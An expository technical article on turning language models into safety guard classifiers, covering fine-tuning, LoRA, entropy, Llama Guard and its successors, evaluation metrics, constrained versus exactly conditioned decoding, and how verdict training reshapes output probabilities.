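# Training language models to give fixed-format safety verdicts instead of free text

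## Background: from text generator to safety classifier

A guard model is a language model trained to decide whether text breaks a safety policy. It takes a user's message or a chatbot's reply and outputs a short verdict in a fixed format, usually "safe", or "unsafe" with a code for the kind of harm. Most guard models started as general-purpose text generators and became classifiers through a relatively short round of extra training. That training changes the probabilities the model assigns to all its possible outputs. Researchers have since asked how far the new probabilities can be trusted, and what the model loses by being trained to answer in a fixed format.

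### Tokens, completions and fine-tuning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Google's dialogue model LaMDA, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022). Given an input text, called the prompt, a language model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The text added this way is called the completion. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the prompt and the earlier tokens, so a two-token completion with probabilities 0.5 and then 0.2 has probability 0.1. The probabilities of all possible completions of a prompt make up the model's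 output distribution for that prompt.

Those probabilities come first from pretraining. Developers run the model on a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it assigns more probability to the token that actually comes next. The largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report of Meta's Llama Team, was pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens. A pretrained model imitates the text in its corpus, including the harmful text. Thoppilan and colleagues found that making their pretrained model larger did little to make its replies safer, which they had expected because the corpus contained both safe and unsafe examples.

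Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, each of which pairs an input $x$ with a target completion $y$. The usual quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the target's token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ are the target tokens before it. Suppose the target is the single token "unsafe" and the model gives it probability 0.25. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is 2 bits. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.15 bits. The probabilities of all next tokens sum to one, so raising the probability of "unsafe" on this input lowers the total probability of the other tokens, which include "safe" and the thousands of tokens that could have started a free-text answer. The loss on this example doesn't depend on how the remaining 0.1 is divided among them.

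Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many developers use low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. Most of a model's parameters are in large matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix $W_0$, of size $d \times k$, and adds to it the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, $B$ of size $d \times r$ and $A$ of size $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and $r = 8$, this reduces the number of trainable parameters from 16.8 million to about 65,000. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, LoRA cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

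The product that LoRA adds can be merged into the frozen matrix so that the model runs no slower than before. Subtracting it again recovers the original matrix, so a developer who fine-tunes a guard this way still has the old text generator. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to build a guard from an 8-billion-parameter model and 40,000 labelled examples.

### Entropy, and two kinds of certainty

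Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

in bits. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and a fair coin toss has exactly 1 bit.

A hypothetical guard that assigns probability 0.9 to one verdict and 0.1 to the other has an entropy of 0.47 bits. By comparison, a hypothetical text generator might write a 100-token continuation in which each token adds an average of 1 bit of entropy, given the tokens before it. These entropies add up to 100 bits, the same as choosing among $2^{100}$ equally likely texts.

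The entropy of a choice between two words is at most 1 bit, which is tiny by the standard of free text. A guard that gives "safe" and "unsafe" 0.5 each therefore has low entropy even though it is completely undecided. "Low entropy" can refer to two different properties, format certainty and decision certainty. Format certainty is the total probability the model gives to the permitted outputs, and decision certainty is the share of that total that goes to the output it favours. The undecided guard has a format certainty of 1 and a decision certainty of 0.5. A chat model with no verdict training might, when asked for a verdict, put 0.18 on "unsafe", 0.02 on "safe" and the other 0.80 on openings such as "This" or "I" (again invented figures). Its format certainty is only 0.2, but its decision certainty is 0.9, so it favours one verdict much more strongly than the guard does.

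### From LaMDA to Llama Guard

LaMDA used its own text completion as a safety classifier. Crowdworkers rated the model's replies against a list of safety objectives, in 8,000 dialogues with 48,000 turns. LaMDA could train only on strings of tokens, so Thoppilan and colleagues wrote each rating as a string containing the conversation, a marker, the reply, the name of the attribute, and a digit, in that order. The string ended in "UNSAFE 1" if the reply broke a safety objective and "UNSAFE 0" if it didn't. They applied the loss only to the digit. To check a new reply, the system appended the attribute name and computed the probability of the desired digit. This took very little extra computation because the model had already processed the conversation and the reply during generation. The system then discarded candidate replies whose safety score fell below a threshold and ranked the rest by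 quality.

LaMDA used a single set of parameters for both conversation and classification. Its fine-tuning mixed the rating strings with ordinary dialogue, where the loss was computed on the reply. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model that only classifies, which set the pattern for later guards. It was made by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on verdicts alone.

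Llama Guard's prompt has four parts. The first is an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the chatbot's. The second is the policy, a numbered list of categories with a plain description of what each covers. The original policy had six categories, including criminal planning, sexual content, and suicide and self-harm. The third part is the conversation, and the last is a description of the required output. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot recommends stealing one from a zoo. The verdict is "safe" for the question and "unsafe" for the reply, with the code "O3", for criminal planning, on a second line.

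Both "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, so the first token the guard generates, the verdict token, gives the whole decision. A developer can stop generation there and use the probability of "unsafe" as a score between 0 and 1. The category codes that follow "unsafe" do not change the verdict.

The training set was small, with 13,997 prompts and responses labeled by Meta's in-house red team, the staff who attack models to find their faults. Inan and colleagues used three quarters of it for fine-tuning, in a single pass of 500 steps. To discourage rote learning, they shuffled the category numbers from one example to the next. In some examples they also deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the label to "safe", so that the right verdict depended on the policy in the prompt. This was meant to let users swap in their own policies.

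Llama Guard's architecture does not restrict it to safety verdicts. It keeps Llama 2's full vocabulary and will continue any text, and Inan and colleagues warn that it may generate unethical or unsafe language if used as a chat model. Other designs cannot generate text because they replace the vocabulary with a classification head, a small new output layer that produces only class scores.

### Guard models in deployed systems

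Guards built from language models dominate the current generation of safety classifiers, according to *Opir* (2026), a preprint on more efficient alternatives. The main families are Meta's Llama Guard, now in its fourth version, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of such systems, covers all five alongside commercial moderation services, though companies may not use the same systems that researchers test. Their output formats vary slightly. Granite Guardian answers "Yes" for unsafe and "No" for safe (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, *Granite Guardian*, 2024). OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, to reason from a policy that the user supplies, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). Unlike Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard also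 explains its verdicts, according to the overview of guards in *TRACE* (2026), another benchmark.

A guard can run at several points before, during, or after a response from the main model that talks to the user. *FreoStream* (2026) compares guards that check the prompt before the main model answers, guards that check the finished response together with its prompt, and streaming guards such as Qwen3Guard-Stream, which check the response token by token as the main model generates it. Guards are also used outside live products. Lek and colleagues mention using them to score red-team attacks and measure refusals on benchmarks.

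Whether a guard checks the input or the output makes a large difference to how often harmless requests are refused. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports results for Llama Guard 3 used with the Llama Team's 405-billion-parameter model. On English text, a guard on the input cut policy violations by 76% but raised refusals of harmless requests by 95%. A guard on the output cut violations by 75% and raised these false refusals by only 25%. Using both cut violations by 86% and roughly doubled false refusals. These changes are relative to the unguarded model's rates, so "95%" means nearly twice as many false refusals as before, which may still be few. A likely reason for the gap is that an alarming question often gets a harmless answer, and only the output guard receives the answer.

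### Measures of a guard's performance

Most studies of guard models compare their verdicts with human labels and count true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The table shows invented results for a test on 1,000 messages, 100 of them unsafe.

| | Verdict "unsafe" | Verdict "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe messages | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 45 | 855 | 900 |

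Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the guard flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flags, 45 of 900, or 0.05. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, 80 of 125, or 0.64. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is 0.71 here, closer to the lower of the two.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 0.935 in this test, but a guard that always answered "safe" would score 0.90 without catching any unsafe messages. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on unsafe messages and the accuracy on harmless ones. Here those are 0.80 and 0.95, which average to 0.875, while the guard that always answers "safe" gets 0.5.

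F1 depends heavily on how common unsafe content is. If only 10 in 1,000 messages are unsafe, the same guard, with the same recall and false-positive rate, correctly flags 8 messages and wrongly flags about 50, so its precision drops to 0.14 and its F1 to 0.24. An F1 from a benchmark where half the items are harmful is therefore a poor guide to performance on live traffic, where most messages are harmless. Similar F1 scores can also result from opposite faults. When the Llama Team tested Llama Guard 3 on model responses, its F1 was 0.862 on multilingual text and 0.825 on conversations involving tools such as web search. It missed about a fifth of the unsafe responses and flagged 3% of the harmless ones on the multilingual text, compared with 12% and 18% on the conversations with tools.

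All of these figures depend on a threshold, the score above which the guard's output counts as "unsafe". ROC-AUC instead summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from 1 down to 0. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect ranking. Padhi and colleagues report 0.871 for Granite Guardian on benchmarks of harmful content. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. A high value is therefore no evidence of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

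Inan and colleagues used a related measure, the area under the curve of precision against recall, which also runs from 0 to 1. On ToxicChat, a set of real exchanges between users and chatbots, Llama Guard reached 0.626 without training on that data. The original Llama 2 never produced a usable "safe" or "unsafe" on the same test, so they entered its score as zero. Because that zero reflects malformed output, the comparison doesn't show whether Llama 2 gave "unsafe" more probability than "safe" on the toxic messages.

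## Restricting outputs by prompt, by decoding rule and by training

The original Llama 2 scored zero on ToxicChat because it never answered in the required format. A developer can prevent such failures by describing the format in the prompt, by blocking tokens that don't fit the format during generation, or by fine-tuning the model on verdicts. People who work with language models call all three "conditioning", although the first changes the model's input, the second changes which tokens it can output, and the third changes its weights.

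### Prompt, decoding rule and weights

Requesting a fixed format in the prompt changes the model's input but not its parameters. The model's output distribution then depends on the whole prompt, including the request. This does not guarantee that the model will follow the format, and it can shift the verdict as well as the format.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, measured the two effects separately on six models of the GPT-3 period. Their measure, the total probability on the listed answers, is the same as format certainty. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, the total was almost zero when the prompt contained neither the question nor the options. Listing the options alone raised it to 67% on average, while accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from random guessing. Adding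 the question then raised accuracy by about 12 points but the total by only 3. Prompts that raised the total did not always raise accuracy. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.84 for two models without instruction training to 1.00 for FLAN-T5, which had received it.

Constrained decoding changes the rule by which software picks tokens and leaves the input and the model's parameters unchanged. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a procedure in which a parser reads the text generated so far and returns the tokens that the format still allows. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and picks from the allowed tokens. This method needs no training, and the text can never break the format. But the developer needs access to the probabilities of the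 whole vocabulary at every step, which OpenAI's service did not provide in 2023.

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, and so its output distribution for every input, whether or not the prompt mentions a format. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, a preprint on classifiers for unsafe prompts, that a guard that generates its verdict has to concentrate probability on a couple of verdict words from a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. Training makes the format very likely but doesn't guarantee it. Its advantage is that it can use thousands of labelled examples, while a prompt can add a policy and a handful of examples, and blocking tokens adds no information about which messages are unsafe.

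Developers can also combine these methods. In *GrammarRL* (2026), the model generates outputs under constrained decoding, and a reward function scores each finished output. Training then adjusts the parameters to raise the reward, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. The parameters therefore adapt to the decoding rule that will apply after training.

### Conditioning in the exact sense

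In probability theory, conditioning has one definite meaning. Let $S$ be the set of permitted outputs and $p(S \mid x)$ the sum of their probabilities for the input $x$. For every $y$ in $S$,

$$p(y \mid x, y \in S) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(S \mid x)}$$

and every other completion gets zero. The denominator is the model's format certainty. The largest value on the left-hand side is its decision certainty.

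Conditioning divides the probability of every permitted output by the same number, so the ratios between them do not change. The chat model in the earlier example favours "unsafe" nine to one both before and after conditioning. *AdapTrack* (2025), a paper on constrained decoding, defines its goal as preserving the ratio that any two valid outputs had in the unrestricted model.

Rejection sampling carries out this conditioning exactly, by drawing complete outputs from the unrestricted model and discarding them until one falls in $S$. This takes $1/p(S \mid x)$ draws on average, which is five for the chat model with a format certainty of 0.2 and would be a thousand at a format certainty of 0.001.

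When every permitted output is a single token, blocking all other tokens gives the same distribution in one step, because rescaling divides each remaining token's probability by the sum of the remaining probabilities. This applies to a guard that stops after the verdict token.

### Verdicts that span several tokens

Blocking and conditioning can give different probabilities when labels have more than one token. Suppose a policy has one category, with the code "S1", so the permitted outputs are "safe" and "unsafe S1". The model's first token is "unsafe" with probability 0.5, "safe" with probability 0.1, and something else with probability 0.4. After "unsafe", the next token is "S1" with probability 0.1. The text always ends after "safe" or "unsafe S1".

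Without restrictions, "safe" has probability 0.1 and "unsafe S1" has probability $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. The format certainty is their sum, 0.15, and dividing by it gives "safe" a probability of two thirds. Token-by-token blocking first rescales the probabilities of the first token alone, which gives "unsafe" $0.5/0.6 = 0.83$. "S1" is then the only token allowed, so it gets probability 1.

| Output | Unrestricted model | Exact conditioning | Token-by-token blocking |
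|---|---|---|---|
| "safe" | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| "unsafe S1" | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Anything else | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The two procedures favour opposite verdicts. At the first step, the blocking rule allows "unsafe" if it can still lead to a permitted output, however unlikely the model is to produce that output.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, gave the general form of the error. To sample from the exact conditional distribution one token at a time, the software has to use

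$$q(w_i \mid w_{<i}) \propto p(w_i \mid w_{<i}) \cdot c(w_{\le i})$$

where $c$ is the probability that the unrestricted model, continuing from this point, would end with a permitted output. In the example $c$ is 0.1 after "unsafe" and 1 after "safe", so the weights are 0.05 and 0.1, which is the correct ratio. Blocking amounts to replacing $c$ with 1 wherever it is above zero.

Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a format that allows only the string 00000 or five binary digits beginning with 1. They asked the model Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1. Without restrictions, about 90% of its strings ended in 1. Under constrained decoding only 30% did, because whenever the first digit was 0, the remaining digits had to be 0 too. The preprint *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified version with an imaginary model that gives all strings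 equal probability. The format allows 17 strings, so each should have probability 1/17, but constrained decoding gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

The exact conditional distribution isn't always better for a guard. In the worked example, the model puts 0.45 on texts that begin with "unsafe" and then break the format, for instance by giving a reason instead of a code. Exact conditioning discards these texts even though they classify the message as unsafe, so the verdict flips to "safe" because of uncertainty about the code. A developer who wants the binary decision can read it from the verdict token, where "unsafe" is five times as likely as "safe", and generate the code afterwards.

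The gap between the two procedures also shrinks as the model puts more probability on correctly formatted outputs. If the model gave "S1" a probability of 0.98 after "unsafe", both procedures would give "unsafe S1" a probability of about 0.83. Token-by-token blocking therefore does little harm to a guard model trained thoroughly on its format, but it can do a lot of harm to a chat model with no such training.

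### Correcting the distortion

Park and colleagues use the term "grammar-aligned decoding" for sampling from the exact conditional distribution. Their algorithm, ASAp, draws many samples. It begins with plain blocking and records how much probability the blocked tokens had at each point in the sample. It uses these records to lower its estimate of $c$ for the next sample. In the worked example, after one draw of "unsafe S1", ASAp records that blocking removed 0.9 of the probability after "unsafe". It lowers its estimate of $c$ there from 1 to 0.1, and the second draw has the correct odds. The estimates need many more samples to converge when outputs are long, and the first sample is always as distorted as under plain blocking.

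Later work has looked for corrections that need less computation. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) treats the methods as versions of one algorithm that differ in how far they back up after an error. Plain blocking backs up by one token, and ASAp goes back to the start. The paper's own method goes back to a random point, most often a recent token where the entropy was high. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) applies Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard technique that reaches a target distribution through many small random changes. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the analysis of the distortion to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check.

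Özgü and colleagues trained a small separate model to predict $c$ from the parser's state and the candidate token, using 1,000 unrestricted outputs for each format. They measured the remaining error as Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The versions that used all the parser's information had an average divergence 4 to 5 times lower than plain blocking and about 10 times lower than ASAp across formats for database queries and bit-vector formulas. Every version took at most 1.25 times as long as plain blocking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

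These methods are for program code and queries, where nobody can list all the valid outputs. A guard with six categories and one code per verdict has only seven permitted outputs. A developer can compute the probability of each and divide it by the total, which gives the exact conditional distribution without sampling.

### Synonyms that share a label's probability

Even exact conditioning works on strings, and several strings can express the same verdict. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, where the options include "Whirlpool bath" and "Puddle". A language model spreads its probability over all possible answers and gives much of it to "Bathtub", which is correct but not on the list. That leaves little for the rare phrase "Whirlpool bath", so "Puddle" can score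 higher even though the model gives correct answers more probability in total.

Restricting a model to fixed verdicts during decoding can make "safe" the most likely output even when the model gives more total probability to words that mean unsafe. Suppose a chat model gives "safe" a probability of 0.3, "unsafe" 0.2, "harmful" 0.25, "dangerous" 0.15 and all other words 0.1. If only "safe" and "unsafe" are permitted, rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 gives "safe" 0.6 and "unsafe" 0.4. But before the restriction, "unsafe", "harmful" and "dangerous" had a combined probability of 0.6, twice that of "safe".

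Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a short neutral text:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

For general-knowledge questions, $x_{\text{domain}}$ is the string "? the answer is:". An answer scores well if the question makes it much more likely, even if the phrase is rare. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, the correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%. On SST-2, which resembles a two-way verdict because the model must label film reviews positive or negative, the same model's accuracy rose from 63.6% to 71.4%. On yes/no questions about a passage, it gained only 1.5 points, and some smaller models got worse.

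Wiegreffe and colleagues note that the probability outside the permitted answers can change the choice only if it is at least as large as the gap between the top two. With two permitted verdicts of probability $a$ and $b$, where $a$ is the larger, synonyms therefore cannot change the verdict if $1 - (a + b) < a - b$, which simplifies to $a > 0.5$. A guard that puts 0.6 on "unsafe" before any rescaling meets this condition. The chat model with 0.18 on "unsafe" does not, despite its high decision certainty, because its other openings could lead to either verdict.

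Wiegreffe and colleagues found that a prompt can often keep a model to the listed options without training. When the prompt listed the options and gave two worked examples, synonyms could have changed at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' answers on each of three datasets. With this prompt, Holtzman and colleagues' correction for synonyms generally lowered the accuracy of the strongest of those models.

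### The dispute over accuracy

Researchers also disagree about whether requiring a format makes a model's answers worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started much of this debate. The team tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The formats ranged from free text to JSON mode, which forces the output into JSON, a standard notation for structured data. Accuracy on the reasoning tasks generally fell as the format became stricter.

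Part of the loss had mundane causes. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo placed the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model answered before reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% in free text to 23.4% when the prompt specified a JSON schema, a list of required fields. But Tam and colleagues report that about 60% of its JSON outputs there had parsing errors, which may explain much of the drop. GPT-4o-mini, a newer model, lost only about 3 points on GSM8K under a strictly enforced schema and gained 3 on the last-letter task.

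Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, a preprint from April, separated the harm done by asking for a format from the harm done by enforcing it. D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick had earlier worked with Park on grammar-aligned decoding, which is based on the assumption that enforcement does the damage. The new experiments tested ten models on competition maths, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and open-ended writing, with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Six models had public weights and 3 to 32 billion parameters. The other four were commercial models, accessed through their providers' structured-output options.

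For the six open models, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it with the request alone. Constrained decoding raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 56% to 92% without making the answers more accurate. Asking for LaTeX also lowered writing quality by about 5 to 16 points on a judge model's scale, and removing the markup before judging made little difference.

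The drop in accuracy appears to come from shorter reasoning. About 71% of the structured outputs were shorter than the free-form answers to the same questions, and correct answers most often became wrong where length changed most. When Lee and colleagues let the models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2.

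The 1.6 points understate the effect blocking can have by itself. Lee and colleagues left out constrained decoding without a format request in the prompt because it produced incoherent text. They therefore measured enforcement only where the prompt had already made the format more likely, which makes blocking distort the output less. Even so, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on maths under enforced XML, where it wrote placeholders instead of solutions. With the request alone, GPT-5.4 nano and two other recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, lost nothing on average.

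In *Capacity, Not Format*, a preprint from June, Fan (2026) argues that how much a required format lowers accuracy depends on how close the task is to the limit of the model's ability. Unlike earlier work, Fan included a control prompt that asks for the same content as the JSON schema, at similar length, but in ordinary prose. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on 100 hard maths problems.

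| Model | Free-form reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Most of Haiku's drop in accuracy came from the limit on output length. A 2,048-token limit cut off 49% of its JSON answers, and raising the limit to 8,192 increased its accuracy to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini's answers were never cut off, and the higher limit barely helped, so its drop in accuracy needs another explanation. Fan suggests that producing valid JSON uses capacity the model also needs for reasoning.

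The evidence that Sonnet is immune is weaker than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated the test of the full JSON schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%. Fan attributes this to changes on the provider's servers, but Sonnet's results under the other conditions stayed stable.

Lee and colleagues found that using a schema did not lower Haiku 4.5's performance. Their result probably differs from Fan's because their schema had only a reasoning field and an answer field, while Fan's had 1,774 characters of instructions. When Fan tested Haiku with a schema of just those two fields, it scored 90.3%, slightly above its free-form result in the same batch.

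Fan also cites a study by Yuan and colleagues (2026), which used causal inference and found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Fan considers this consistent with the results on GSM8K, which was easy for all four models and where JSON changed accuracy by at most 4 points. Lee and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the task, with significant effects in 41 of 48 comparisons on competition maths but only 7 of 48 on the science questions. However, the science set had only 198 questions, so it could detect only larger effects.

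Nearly all of this work tests reasoning or writing, and none of it tests guard models. The closest evidence comes from four classification tasks in Tam and colleagues, one of which is recognising stereotypes. On these tasks, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better, and it markedly improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's performance at choosing among 49 medical diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers reduces errors.

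A bare verdict is stricter than most of these formats because it has no field for reasoning. Fan tested a similar schema, which held only the final answer, on the hard maths problems. GPT-4o's score fell from 56% to 17% with this schema, then rose to 59% when one reasoning field was added. A guard would have a comparable drop only on messages whose safety it cannot judge without writing out intermediate steps.

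## What training on verdicts does to the output distribution

Unlike constrained decoding, fine-tuning on verdicts changes the model's own probabilities. The gradient of the loss shows how much of this change affects the format and how much affects the decision.

### One training step

A language model first computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

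$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the correct verdict token is $v$, the loss on it is $-\log p_v$, which equals $-z_v + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ with natural logarithms. Its derivative with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = v]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[i = v]$ is 1 for the correct verdict and 0 for every other token. The gradient is the model's distribution minus the target distribution, a difference that Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, call the prediction error. Training moves the logits the opposite way. The correct verdict's logit rises in proportion to $1 - p_v$, and every other token's logit falls in proportion to its own probability.

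Suppose the correct verdict is "unsafe" and the model gives it a probability of 0.03, with 0.02 on "safe" and 0.01 on each of 95 other tokens. For simplicity, suppose also that one training step subtracts exactly the gradient from the logits. The logit of "unsafe" rises by 0.97, that of "safe" falls by 0.02, and each of the others falls by 0.01. After the softmax, "unsafe" has a probability of 0.076.

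A token's probability can rise even though its logit falls. To first order, Huang and colleagues' equations give

$$\Delta p_i = p_i \Big( \Delta z_i - \sum_j p_j \, \Delta z_j \Big)$$

so a token gains probability whenever its logit changes by more than the probability-weighted average. Suppose the model had put the whole 0.95 on a single opening, such as "This". The logit of "This" then falls by 0.95, and this frees so much probability that "safe" gains as well.

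| | Before | After, if 95 tokens share the 0.95 | After, if "This" has all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unsafe" | 0.030 | 0.076 | 0.170 |
| "safe" | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.042 |
| Everything else | 0.950 | 0.905 | 0.788 |
| Format certainty | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Decision certainty | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Decision certainty ends up the same in both cases because it depends only on the gap between the two verdicts' logits, which widens by 0.99 either way.

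Training a model against the wrong verdict can also lower the probability of the right one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses updates that reverse the sign of the gradient, which occur in machine unlearning and some preference-training methods. These updates move probability from unlikely tokens to the most likely one. If the model with 0.95 on "This" took one such step against "safe", the probability of "safe" would fall to 0.003, but that of "unsafe" would also fall, from 0.03 to 0.012, and that of "This" would rise to 0.985.

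Real training changes parameters, and all prompts share the same parameters, so a step on one prompt also changes the output on others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-refusal, describes this for the first generated token:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \approx -\eta \, \mathcal{A}(x') \, \mathcal{K}(x', x) \, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the prediction error on the training prompt $x$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how much the parameters that affect the logits on $x$ also affect the logits on another prompt $x'$. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability.

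A guard's training prompts all end with the same request for a verdict, so $\mathcal{K}$ is probably large between them. Averaged over equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, the first step in the example above would raise the logit of "unsafe" by 0.47 and that of "safe" by 0.48, and lower all the others. Every example pushes the model towards the format, but safe and unsafe examples push its decision in opposite directions. This suggests that the model will learn the format early and the decision more slowly, since it has to learn the decision from differences between prompts.

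### Splitting the loss and the entropy

Let $q$ be the model's format certainty, the total probability of the permitted outputs. For a one-token verdict, the loss is the sum of a format part and a decision part:

$$-\log_2 p_v = -\log_2 q \;-\; \log_2 \frac{p_v}{q}$$

In the example, the probability of "unsafe" starts at 0.03 and $q$ at 0.05. The initial loss is 5.06 bits, of which 4.32 (about 85%) come from the format and 0.74 from the decision about whether the message is safe.

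Entropy splits in a similar way:

$$H = h(q) + q\,H_{\text{inside}} + (1-q)\,H_{\text{outside}}$$

The first term, $h(q) = -q \log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$, is the uncertainty about whether the output will be permitted. $H_{\text{inside}}$ is the entropy among the permitted outputs after their probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, and $H_{\text{outside}}$ is the same quantity for all other outputs.

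In a hypothetical model, the first token is a verdict with probability $q = 0.3$. When it is a verdict, the split between the two verdicts is 0.6 to 0.4. The other first tokens have an entropy of 8 bits among themselves, the same as 256 equally likely tokens. After training, $q$ is 0.999 and the split between the verdicts is 0.9 to 0.1, but the entropy among the other first tokens is still 8 bits.

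| Source of entropy, in bits | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the output is a verdict, $h(q)$ | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Which verdict, $q\,H_{\text{inside}}$ | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Which other output, $(1-q)\,H_{\text{outside}}$ | 5.60 | 0.01 |
| Total | 6.77 | 0.49 |

The whole drop of 6.3 bits comes from the format. The decision's contribution to the total grew, even though the choice between verdicts became less uncertain, because $H_{\text{inside}}$ fell from 0.97 to 0.47 bits while its weight in the sum rose from 0.3 to 0.999. If training had taught only the format and left the verdicts split 0.6 to 0.4, the total would still have fallen by 85%, to 0.99 bits. A large drop in output entropy after fine-tuning is therefore no evidence that a guard has learned to tell safe from unsafe.

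### How much uncertainty should remain

Every training target starts with a verdict, so moving probability from other tokens to the verdicts always lowers the average loss, and the optimal format certainty is 1.

In theory, training removes the uncertainty about the format but leaves as much uncertainty about the decision as the labels contain, because people disagree about labels. Suppose annotators label prompts of a certain kind "unsafe" a fraction $t$ of the time. Averaged over those labels, the gradient on the "unsafe" logit is $p_{\text{unsafe}} - t$, which reaches zero when the model's probability equals $t$. If 7 in 10 labels are "unsafe", the best prediction is 0.7, with an entropy of 0.88 bits, and a more confident model would have a higher average loss.

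Aegis 2.0 is a public collection of user prompts with human safety labels. Alderete and colleagues, who used it for the experiments described below, report that its annotators agreed 74% of the time. They audited the training data and found 165 prompts that appear with both labels. If such a prompt appears once as "safe" and once as "unsafe", the best prediction is a probability of 0.5 for each label, and no amount of training on those two rows can bring their average loss below 1 bit.

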